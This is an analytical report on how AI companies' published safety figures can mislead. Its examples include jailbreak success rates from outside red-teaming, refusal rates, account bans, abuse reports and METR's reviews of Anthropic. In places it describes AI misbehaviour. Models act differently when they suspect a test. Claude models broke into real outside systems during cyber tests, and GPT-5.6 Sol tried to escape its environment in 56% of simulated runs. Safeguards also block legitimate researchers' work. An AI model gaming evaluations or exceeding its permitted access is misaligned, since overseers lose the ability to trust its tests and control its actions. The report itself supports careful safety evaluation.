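OpenAI reports the 8.5% as a result for the model's trained refusals. The company adds classifiers, stricter limits for accounts it considers risky, and later investigation, so the figure does not describe the share of attacks that would succeed against the product.

Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) say in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* that a robustness claim has to identify the system, the behaviour that counts as acceptable, the test conditions and the pass mark. They add that evidence gathered under one set of conditions doesn't carry over to others and can go out of date. OpenAI identifies the system and the behaviour for its 91.5% figure but gives no pass mark and almost nothing about the conditions.

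On cyber misuse, Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 reports no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. That doesn't rule out less severe ones, and how much it means depends on how hard people looked. The card also reports that Fable 5.1 produces fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch, but still blocks more than Claude Opus 5.

Both comparisons need care. Fable 5's launch is a favourable baseline, because Anthropic was working to reduce the model's false alarms soon afterwards. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a June 2026 statement in which the company said that keeping its safeguards robust would mean more false positives for a while, and that it was tuning the classifiers to trigger less often on harmless requests. A comparison with Fable 5 as it stood in September would probably show a smaller improvement. The gap with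 Opus 5 may partly reflect different rules. When it released Opus 5, Anthropic began to let all users search source code for security flaws, which Fable 5's safeguards had restricted.

Anthropic defines a false positive as a use that the classifier "is not intended to block". According to the same passage, the classifiers deliberately block some harmless uses as a precaution. Blocking a security researcher's honest work in that category is a drawback of the safeguard but doesn't count as a false positive, so the false positive count could fall to zero while researchers still lost access.

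Even a complete set of figures wouldn't show how effective a safeguard needs to be. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. The companies also tended to promise to develop safeguards without specifying them in advance. Stelling and colleagues concede that low scores may be natural in so young a field, and nobody knows what attack success rate would make a biological attack acceptably unlikely. But without a measurable commitment, a company can call almost any result sufficient after the fact. It could, for example, commit to delaying a release if testers find a universal jailbreak within a stated number of hours.

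### What outside testers found

Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI gave every company the same test in June and July 2026. They built 1,000 attacks by combining known techniques at random, and one experienced red-teamer built another 500. An AI model drafted the 360 harmful requests, and outside specialists reviewed half of them. The requests covered chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive and cyber threats, with 72 on each.

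An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if, in at least one field, it worked on four of eight requests, then on half of another 24, and finally on at least 75% of all 72. The costs are for finding one by random search.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost to find one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
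| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The differences between companies are far too large to be due to chance. But the figures depended heavily on the choice of attacks. On Grok 4.5, 6% of the random attacks worked, compared with 77% of the expert's attacks, which weren't tailored to any model.

The automated grading probably makes the counts too low. When Timm and colleagues checked 600 answers by hand, the graders had missed 23.6% of the successful attacks and wrongly counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. If those error rates applied evenly, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69%, below the 75% mark. The errors probably cluster on particular attacks and requests, so the true effect is hard to calculate. The ranking probably still holds, since the miss rates for Grok and Gemini were similar.

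The zeros for Fable 5 and Sol deserve more caution than the high numbers. The test used only fixed attacks. Timm and colleagues write that adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress, so leaving them out matters most for the two models that came out best. A model can also score zero even if some attacks work on a third of the requests in a field. About a quarter of those attacks would get past the first stage, but almost none would reach the 75% mark at the last stage.

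FAR.AI's count of zero universal attacks on Sol is compatible with the model's 59% refusal rate on OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI reported the model's refusals, while FAR.AI attacked the product with whatever other protections OpenAI runs behind it. The prompts were also different, and an attack that succeeds only occasionally doesn't count as universal.

Newer models don't necessarily resist attacks better. The expert's attacks found biological jailbreaks in Grok 4.3 but not in Grok 4.5, which had at least as many jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 in each of the other four fields. Timm and colleagues plan to update their leaderboard as companies release models, and the July results don't cover Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra. The leaderboard ranks models only on how well they resist attacks, so a model that refused to discuss chemistry at all would do very well.

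FAR.AI is independent of the companies but has had dealings with them. Cunningham and colleagues thank it for testing versions of Anthropic's classifiers, and it showed the companies its full report before publication so that they could correct errors and fix weaknesses.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also tests safeguards, often before release. It tested prototypes of Anthropic's first classifiers and versions of their successor, and OpenAI gave it early access to the safeguards for o3 and o4-mini. The companies credit the institute with this work, but their accounts don't include its results, so readers can't tell how many weaknesses it found or whether the companies fixed them before release. A company's statement that the UK government tested its safeguards is therefore much weaker evidence than a published result, even an unfavourable one.

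### Tests of the wrong version

A fair test has to target the version people use. Suppose a charity questions a chatbot through the company's developer interface and finds that a fifth of its answers about how to vote are wrong. The company objects that some of its safeguards are active only on its ordinary website.

The objection would be reasonable, because a company's own app can add instructions and filters that software developers don't get when they connect to the model directly. The charity could settle this by repeating the test on the website. If the website did about as badly, the missing safeguards couldn't explain much of the error rate. The objection often doesn't hold for misuse. A voter will probably use the website, but an attacker can choose whichever route has the weakest protection, so a company can't dismiss a successful attack through the developer interface by pointing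 out that the website would have stopped it.

Companies' own documents also mix configurations. Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1 are the same model, but Fable has extra classifiers. Anthropic ran its standard safety tests for the September card on Mythos, so the results reflect the model's training and may understate the protection Fable's users get. Anthropic has also mislabelled results. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it corrected "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections.

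OpenAI labels some of its Astra results more clearly. In a simulated hacking exercise, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI explains in the announcement that both models ran without the cyber safeguards that customers' versions have. Without that note, a reader could easily assume the 56% applied to the version customers use.

### Models that suspect a test

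A test of the right version can still mislead if the model behaves differently because it is being tested. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use, which makes testing before release less reliable.

Suppose a model refuses 99% of harmful requests when it suspects a test and 90% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test 90% of the time during testing, it will fail to refuse 1.9% of harmful requests. If it suspects one only 10% of the time in real use, it will fail to refuse 9.1%, nearly five times the published rate.

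A count of how often a model identifies a situation as a possible test doesn't establish that this changes its behaviour. The count would also mean less if the model identified possible tests just as often in ordinary conversations. Any change could go in either direction, because a model that treats a situation as unreal might help with a request it would otherwise refuse.

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently than it does in ordinary use. Among misuse safeguards, this mainly affects refusals, because they depend on the model's own judgement. A separate classifier that scores the text of a conversation is much less able to act differently in a test, although it can still do worse on real attacks that differ from its training examples. A developer could measure the effect on refusals by sending the model the same harmful requests in two forms, one resembling a standard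 test and the other resembling ordinary use, and publishing the refusal rate for each form and how often the model suspected a test.

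## Figures AI companies publish from live use

Once a model is on sale, its developer can study real attacks in its logs instead of imitating them. But nobody has labelled which conversations were harmful. The company can count only the misuse it detects, so its figures depend on how it searches for misuse as well as on how people use the model.

### Banned accounts

Every six months, Anthropic updates its Transparency Hub page with the number of accounts it has banned. The first row of the table is from Anthropic (2025), and the others are from the August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026 updates.

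| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods. More people may have misused Claude, Anthropic may have become better at catching them, or it may have begun banning people for things it used to let pass. A growing number of users would raise the count too. Anthropic doesn't give the reasons for the bans or the number of users.

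Anthropic widened its stated grounds for bans, but too early to explain the biggest jump in the total. In August 2025 it described bans as a response to breaches of its Usage Policy. By January 2026 it had added its terms of service and its rules on which countries may use Claude, so the total can now include people whose only offence was signing up from a country that isn't allowed. This may partly explain why bans doubled in late 2025. The wording was the same in July 2026, although Anthropic may have enforced it more strictly.

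In early 2026, 42,000 appeals against Anthropic's bans succeeded. About 13,000 would have succeeded if the extra bans had been as sound as the earlier ones and Anthropic had judged appeals in the same way. Anthropic therefore probably either lowered its threshold for banning people or became more willing to reverse bans.

Successful appeals aren't a good measure of wrongful bans, however. The 42,000 successful appeals are 0.4% of all bans, but many people who lose an account unfairly will just open another or leave. If only one in five wrongly banned users appealed and won, there would have been 210,000 wrongful bans, or 1.8%. Anthropic could get a much better estimate by having staff recheck a random sample of bans.

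Suppose a company bans 100,000 accounts in one half-year and 400,000 in the next, for a single reason each time. To distinguish between possible explanations for the rise, the company runs the first period's detection software and criteria (the "old rule") unchanged on the second period's traffic. Reviewers also label a random sample of conversations from each period.

| What changed | Total users | Bans under the old rule | Harmful share of the sample, old definition | Extra harmful cases under the new definition |
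|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four times as many users | ×4 | 400,000 | Same | None |
| Misuse four times as common | Same | 400,000 | ×4 | None |
| Better detection | Same | 100,000 | Same | None |
| Looser definition | Same | 100,000 | Same | Many |

Each row has a different pattern, so a reader with all four figures could tell the explanations apart. In practice, several things change at once, and the old rule gradually stops working as people learn to avoid it. The sample is also hard to collect, because misuse is rare and somebody has to read private conversations. But the number of users would be easy to publish, and Anthropic could run last year's rule on this year's traffic without anybody reading more conversations.

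Even a perfect count of accounts wouldn't measure the scale of misuse. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports Anthropic's allegation that Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, drew more than 151 million exchanges from Claude between May and July 2026 to train its own models. At the peak, more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts were making nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or roughly 850 each. Banning all 3,500 would add 0.03% to a total of 11.4 million bans.

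### Reports of child abuse material

US law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material they find to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit that passes the reports to the police. According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, the company filed 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, 69% more than the 75,027 it filed a year earlier.

OpenAI's 2025 figure for child exploitation reports was about 80 times the one for early 2024. *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*, a WIRED story, mentions increased capacity to review cases, new features that let people upload images, and a growing number of users. All three pushed the count up, and nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of the rise came from an increase in abuse. OpenAI also notes that it may report the same user or image more than once.

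Anthropic's count went from 613 pieces of content in early 2025 to 5,005 in late 2025, and then to 15,079 reports in early 2026. The last figure uses a different unit, since one report can contain several pieces. Anthropic also added a classifier that looks for new abuse images. Previously, it only compared uploads with the digital fingerprints (hashes) of known ones.

In the 2026 breakdown, only 2,018 of the reports came from the new classifier and 12,614 came from matching fingerprints, so the classifier explains little of the rise. Fingerprint matching is the closest thing in these figures to a constant detection rule, although the list of known images keeps growing and Anthropic may have scanned more of its products. More users, more scanning or more abuse must explain the rest of the rise.

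The number of reports can also mean something quite different from what readers assume. NCMEC received 485,000 AI-related reports in the first half of 2025, compared with 67,000 in the whole of 2024, and the New York Times described a flood of AI-generated abuse images. Pfefferkorn explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that Bloomberg later discovered Amazon had filed 380,000 of the reports, none of which concerned AI-generated images. Amazon had been scanning its AI training data for copies of known abuse images, and its reports had the "Generative AI" box ticked. It had also set the scan to be over-inclusive, so many of the matches were false.

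Amazon searched harder than its competitors, which made it look like the worst offender. By the end of 2025 the AI-related total had reached 1.5 million reports, 1.1 million of them from Amazon, according to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*. Among the rest, about 7,000 reports concerned people generating or possessing AI-made abuse images, and about 175,000 concerned people who uploaded a file and tried to alter it or use it to make new material. Those numbers are serious, but far below 1.5 million. The mistake has persisted despite the correction. *Position*, a 2026 paper by Kale, Portnoff and colleagues for a leading machine learning conference, still cites more than 440,000 reports of AI-generated material for the first half of 2025.

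The reports also understate the amount of AI-generated material. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff labelled more than 158,000 files as AI-generated, while the companies that submitted them had marked only about 11,000.

Changes in the law can also raise counts. Reports of child sex trafficking from all sources rose by 323% in 2025. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* links the rise to a 2024 US law that required companies to report this crime for the first time.

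Kale and colleagues point out that American law forbids anyone to generate such images deliberately, even to test a safeguard. Developers therefore test with harmless stand-ins or not at all. Outsiders have little evidence besides the live counts of how well a model resists this kind of misuse, so the ambiguity of those counts is a bigger problem here than for cyberattacks.

### Operations disrupted

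Both companies also publish threat reports, which describe groups they caught misusing their models. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea* reports that OpenAI had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) names seven operations, and its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) covers two clusters of accounts. The companies choose which cases to write up, so the drop from seven to two doesn't mean that misuse fell. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes its cases as "the most notable and novel" rather than as typical misuse.

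Counting operations also gives equal weight to operations that did very different amounts of harm. One of OpenAI's seven was a romance scam that probably defrauded hundreds of people a month, although the main evidence for its size is what the scammers typed into ChatGPT, which OpenAI couldn't verify. Another involved a Chinese campaign against the politician Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. OpenAI found videos from that campaign with no more than four views each.

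Anthropic reports that none of its cases between December 2025 and August 2026 involved its most capable models, Claude Fable and the Mythos class, except one in which somebody copied a model's abilities by training on its answers. It attributes this at least partly to the models' safeguards, which is plausible. But Fable 5 was available for only the last few months of that period, and Anthropic doesn't give the model's share of traffic. If those models had handled 5% of traffic and been misused at the same rate as the others, there would have been a 36% chance that none of 20 cases involved them.

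### OpenAI's 65% to 80%

The most prominent live-use figure about harm to users comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). It claims that an update cut answers that fell short of OpenAI's desired behaviour by 65% to 80% in conversations about mental health. OpenAI supports the claim with three kinds of measurement, which give different numbers. The middle column of the table converts OpenAI's published pass rates into reductions.

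| Kind of conversation | Live use, compared with August's GPT-5 | Automated tests, compared with August's GPT-5 | Clinicians' ratings, compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 89% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 61% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 80% | 94% | 42% |

OpenAI defined undesired answers in guides, which it calls taxonomies, that describe good and bad responses. It used these guides both to train the model and to score it. Outside clinicians reviewed the definitions, and more than 170 of them helped, some by writing ideal answers and some by rating the model's. Using the same guides for training and scoring is acceptable, but the score then measures how well the model learned OpenAI's guides, and it won't reflect any problem the guides leave out.

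The headline improvement is relative to the version of GPT-5 from 15 August 2025, ten weeks before the announcement. The clinicians compared the update with an older model, GPT-4o, and found a smaller improvement. If both sets of figures described the same conversations, August's GPT-5 would have given 1.7 times as many undesired answers about psychosis and mania as GPT-4o, and 2.9 times as many about emotional reliance. Part of the headline improvement would then be a recovery from August's poorer results. This calculation can't establish that, because the conversations and graders were different, but the last column is the relevant one for someone who had been using GPT-4o.

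The automated tests favour the update for another reason. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the company built them around cases its existing models were handling badly, then ran them on the August model. That model was bound to do poorly, and it passed only 27% of the mental health test. OpenAI warns that these error rates don't represent ordinary traffic.

Clinicians agreed on whether an answer was undesirable only 71% to 77% of the time, and two people labelling answers by coin toss would agree 50% of the time. Disagreement can also make a real improvement look smaller. Suppose each clinician misjudges 15% of answers at random, so that two of them agree 74.5% of the time, within OpenAI's range. If the true share of undesired answers fell from 40% to 10%, a 75% reduction, they would record a fall from 43% to 22%, a 49% reduction. Random mistakes could therefore account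 for much of the gap between the first column and the last. Clinicians may also disagree because they hold different views about what a good answer is, in which case there is no true figure to measure.

Fewer undesired answers need not mean less harm:

- **Severity.** OpenAI counts any answer that doesn't "fully comply" with its guide. Suppose that 90 of every 100 undesired answers merely forgot to mention a helpline and ten encouraged a delusion. If the update fixed 65 of the helpline answers and none of the others, OpenAI could truthfully report a 65% reduction.
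- **Missed conversations.** OpenAI has to detect a conversation about suicide before it can score the answer. It is open about the difficulty of doing so. People who only hint at their distress are probably both harder to detect and more likely to get a bad answer.
- **Absolute numbers.** OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, or 150,000 people for every 100 million users. It doesn't say what share of them got a bad answer before or after the update, so nobody can work out how many people the 65% affected.
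- **Outcomes.** OpenAI measured what the model wrote and not what happened to anybody. A perfect reply may not help, and a person may ignore a bad one.

OpenAI could learn more about outcomes by giving the next such update to a random half of users first, then asking a sample from each half how they were doing and whether they had sought help. Many wouldn't reply, and the questions would need care, but a difference between the halves would be evidence about how users fared, rather than about the text of their conversations.

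Later evidence supports the direction of the claim more than its size. Within about a month, British researchers and psychologists tested ChatGPT by role-playing disturbed users. OECD's *ChatGPT-5 Provides Unsafe Mental Health Advice, UK Study Finds* (2025) records the test in its list of AI incidents. eWeek's *Experts Sound Alarm as ChatGPT-5 Reinforces Delusions, Study Finds* reports that the model did not at first challenge a character who spoke of purifying himself and his wife with fire. The test shows that serious failures remained, but a 65% reduction would still leave many of them, and a few conversations can't show how common they were.

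In May 2026 OpenAI published new figures, which readers can't compare with the old ones. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses improved by 50% in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm. That figure is the rise in safe responses, so it doesn't show how much unsafe ones fell. Going from 40% to 60% safe and going from 60% to 90% safe are both 50% improvements, but the first cuts unsafe responses by a third and the second by three-quarters.

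The new rate can't exceed 100%, so a 50% increase means the old rate was at most 67%. At least a third of the answers in that test therefore fell short before the update. Yet OpenAI had announced in October that its models were over 95% reliable in difficult long conversations. The May test was probably harder, since it concentrated on risks that emerge gradually. If so, the 95% depended heavily on which conversations OpenAI had chosen.

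The best independent evidence is from Transluce, a non-profit that studies how AI models behave, which simulated more than 50,000 conversations. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that leading models had become far less likely to explicitly encourage suicide or reinforce delusions. Most still too readily helped with tasks such as writing a farewell note when the user's distress should have been obvious. Those conversations would be the hardest for a detector to flag because the request looks like ordinary writing help.

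### Incidents and how hard anyone looked

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. UK government testers reported a separate incident. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

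Ranking companies by number of incidents can be misleading because the count depends on how many runs each company searched. Suppose company A searches the logs of a million test runs and finds four break-ins, while company B searches 50,000 and finds none. If B's models broke in as often as A's, B would have an 82% chance of finding none. By the rule of three, B's true rate could be up to 60 per million runs, or 15 times A's. A company that searched no logs would also report no incidents, and its true rate could be anything.

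A company that publishes an incident count should also report how many runs it examined, how it chose them, and what its tools would have flagged. It can test its search by hiding fake break-ins in the logs. If the search finds 15 of 20 fakes, it probably catches about three-quarters of real break-ins, so four real discoveries suggest a total of five or six. Another option is to have two teams search separately. If one finds six incidents, the other finds five, and three are on both lists, the estimated total is 6 × 5 ÷ 3 = 10, although the teams found only eight. The true number is probably higher still, because both teams will tend to find the obvious incidents.

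A count of zero can also mean that a safeguard wasn't running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one such gap, which Anthropic disclosed itself. From May 2025 to April 2026, its classifiers against biological weapons did not run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms, where about 50,000 people had generated 133 million exchanges. The classifiers therefore blocked none of those exchanges, regardless of what people had asked.

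Misuse counts depend on search effort in the same way. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* attributes the company's leads to its own detection tools, enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources. A developer without such staff or partners would have far fewer cases to publish. A reader should therefore give a company some credit for a long, specific list of incidents, and be suspicious of an empty one until the company explains how it searched.

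### Users who go to another model

The campaign against Takaichi is also the clearest published example of displacement between AI models. In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning it, and the model refused. At the end of the month, the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on what was plainly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The refusal was a success by OpenAI's own measures, and OpenAI learned that the campaign had continued only because the user returned. A more careful user would have left no trace of what happened after the refusal.

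The user's messages also described an organisation of at least hundreds of staff that ran Chinese models, including DeepSeek and Qwen, on its own computers. Those are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer seeing the requests. Kale and colleagues describe people using image models in the same way to make child abuse images. Neither case shows how many people switched to such models after a refusal, since many may have used them from the start.

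More often, the companies see people using several models at once. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports a growing number of such cases, including a probable Russian influence operation that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video tools. If one company bans such users, they can carry on with the other tools they already use.

FAR.AI's estimates of the cost to break each model differ more than a hundredfold and are lowest for Grok 4.5, which shows how easy it could be for attackers to switch models. Timm and colleagues conclude that terrorists whom one model stops "could potentially shop around" for another, but they infer this from the prices and didn't observe anyone doing it. If attackers do shop around, the capable model that is cheapest to break determines how well the public is protected. Making Fable ten times harder to break would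 then improve Anthropic's figures but do almost nothing to stop an attacker willing to use Grok.

However, some attackers may not switch to another model. Someone acting on impulse may stop at the first refusal, and a model that is easy to break may also be less useful. Thieves had an easy way around American chip cards, yet many kept committing fraud in shops. Nobody has published data on how many AI users give up after a refusal and how many move on.

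A single company can't produce those data, because its logs look the same whether a person gives up after a refusal or opens a competitor's app. It can measure movement only between its own models. Anthropic, for example, could publish how often an account blocked by Fable's classifiers sent a similar request to one of the company's less restricted models within a day. That figure would also help explain why Anthropic's threat reports contain so few Fable cases.

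Tracing people across companies would require a way to recognise the same person in two sets of logs, such as a payment card, phone number or device, and a record of what the person was doing before the refusal or ban. Suppose company A bans 1,000 accounts and 300 of the owners are using company B's model a month later. If 250 of them were already using it, at most 50 moved because of the ban. Without the earlier record, all 300 would appear to have moved because of it.

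Child protection offers a partial precedent. By the end of 2025, NCMEC was sharing fingerprints of more than 12 million known abuse images and videos with 78 companies, which had joined voluntarily. This works because a fingerprint can identify copies of a file. It can't identify a person who changes their email address and rewords a question, so AI companies would have to share customer details, probably through a neutral body that could match them without showing each company the others' lists. Privacy law would limit what they could share.

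AI companies could avoid sharing identities by comparing their totals before and after one company tightens a safeguard, as a trade body can for bank fraud. The totals would miss small movements, and the comparison wouldn't work if several companies tightened safeguards at once.

Even identifying the model someone has moved to can be difficult. Anthropic alleges, according to Internazionale, that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi chatbot, and DeepSeek passed their customers' live conversations to Claude and used the answers as training data. If that is right, someone Claude refused could have gone to Kimi and reached Claude again through somebody else's account. Other misusers worked through stolen credentials, including attackers who, by Anthropic's account, used a stolen AI key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Any estimate from tracing would be a minimum, because it would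 miss these routes and everyone who runs a model on their own computer.

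## Outside checks on reported figures

The sixth check on an effectiveness figure is to ask who outside the organisation could have caught a mistake in it. For an AI company, that depends mostly on what it lets outsiders see. Owotogbe and colleagues distinguish three kinds of access. Auditors with black-box access can only send a system messages and read its replies. White-box access also lets them inspect the model's internal workings, such as its parameters. Outside-the-box access lets them read the company's code, documents, data and internal test results. Someone checking a published figure usually needs these records more than the parameters, because a wrong denominator or a filter that nobody switched on shows up in the records.

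### Tests that anyone can run

Testing a model through an ordinary account is cheap and lets a tester put the same questions to every company's model. Most public data on the safety of AI models come from the developers' own tests, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The AI security start-up Gray Swan wants to collect independent results in one place. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in early December 2026, has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models.

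Two of the benchmarks measure how well safeguards resist requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. Gray Swan publishes the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The last column converts the chemical figure into the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 50 attempts, assuming the attempts are independent.

| Model | Chemical, one attempt | Biological, one attempt | Chemical, 50 attempts |
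|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 51% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 95% |

Nobody could build this table from the companies' own publications, since each company writes its own questions and decides what counts as a success. Gray Swan keeps its questions private so that developers can't train on them, but this means readers have to trust its choice of questions and its grading. Gray Swan also sells AI protection products, so it gains if customers think the built-in safeguards are weak. It publishes an independence policy and a way to report errors, which helps.

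Gray Swan also runs public contests, and the latest shows that a rate per attempt can hide large differences between participants. Between 16 and 27 November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models and achieved 157,308 breaks, a rate of 2.8%. Only 1,179 people (26%) achieved any breaks. If every message had the same 2.8% chance of success, about 26% of people would have achieved a break after 11 messages each, yet the average participant sent more than 1,200. A minority must have sent most of the messages or achieved most of the breaks, and probably both. The 2.8% would therefore fall if the next contest attracted more beginners, even if the models were no safer.

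Gray Swan counts every message as an attempt, so an attack that takes five messages to work counts as one success in five attempts. The differences between models are more reliable than the average success rate, because participants don't know which model they are attacking. Success rates ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

Rates like these leave out what a company does after the attempt. If OpenAI closed accounts after five blocked requests, an attacker with one account would have about a 7% chance against Astra instead of 51%, but OpenAI would score the same on a benchmark of single attempts as a company that never bans anybody. Such a benchmark also leaves out monitoring that leads to an investigation a week later. Outside tests can miss weaknesses too, because testers with ordinary accounts can't examine models that a company uses only internally, or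 notice that a filter is off on a platform they can't reach.

A break rate also leaves out false alarms. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes an index that measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It combines four public question sets with the company's own test, which uses common attack techniques. Because the index counts both kinds of request, a model can't get a top score by refusing everything. But a combined score has to give each kind of error a weight. If the two halves counted equally, a model that refused 99% of harmful requests and answered 80% of harmless ones would tie with one that managed 90% and 89%, though a biosecurity official would probably prefer the first and a chemistry teacher the second.

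Side-by-side tests can also inform standards. In July, FAR.AI tested four models against the same attacks, and it published a minimum standard with the results in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The standard includes only defences that some developers already use, so a company can't easily call it impractical.

### Reviews from inside a company

The clearest recent case of an outsider correcting an AI company's figure concerns the speed of the company's research, not a safeguard. It is still a good test of how such checks work, and the figure matters for safety because Anthropic's safety policy requires the company to respond if AI speeds up its research beyond a set threshold.

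In August 2026, Anthropic published a Risk Report saying that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled the speed (summarised in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs*, 2026). Anthropic was less sure in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was a factor of just under two. The company thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that a factor above two "seems plausible". METR, a non-profit that tests frontier AI models, read the private version and calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

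Anthropic's public statement was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2. But a reader told "not yet by a factor of 2" could reasonably imagine 1.4, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording also left out the uncertainty, which mattered more than the exact figure. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, a correction that no test through a public account could have produced.

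METR did the review as part of a much larger investigation, published in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators did roughly the work of 2.5 full-time people and were at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and saw internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

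METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. In its main measurement, an index combining many benchmark scores grew 1.9 times as fast as before. Under other reasonable choices of analysis the factor ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and it was 1.4 when METR included every developer's models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone with only the public models could still argue that the pace hadn't changed except for one jump, though the unreleased models make that argument much harder.

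Readers can't fully follow METR's reasoning, however, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to keep out confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. That makes the loss worse than if the evidence had pointed one way, since a trusted summary would then have done nearly as well.

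METR's three reviews of Anthropic from autumn 2026 had different terms.

| Subject of the review | What METR worked from | Anthropic's rights over the text | Redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk that models act against their users' or developer's aims | The internal Risk Report | Veto publication or redact any part | None |
| Automated research, August report | The private report and extensive internal data | Redact non-public information | METR described those that mattered |
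| Research speed-up | Eleven weeks inside the company | Redact non-public information | Most of the most informative evidence |

The review with the least access had no redactions, probably because it contained little that Anthropic needed to hide. A lack of redactions therefore doesn't show that a check was thorough. The veto in the top row matters even though Anthropic didn't use it, because readers might never learn of a review that a company had blocked. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose these terms in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* and call their review relatively lightweight. They made small changes after feedback from Anthropic, but none to their conclusions.

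Anthropic has since loosened its terms. In October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would get access much like an employee's. According to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, the team has six people, with company hardware and a place to work, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. There is some evidence that working closely with Anthropic hasn't made METR reluctant to criticise it. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the previous report, from February 2026, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low.

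On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on observations of current ones. The company and the evaluator now agree that the threshold applies, though for somewhat different reasons.

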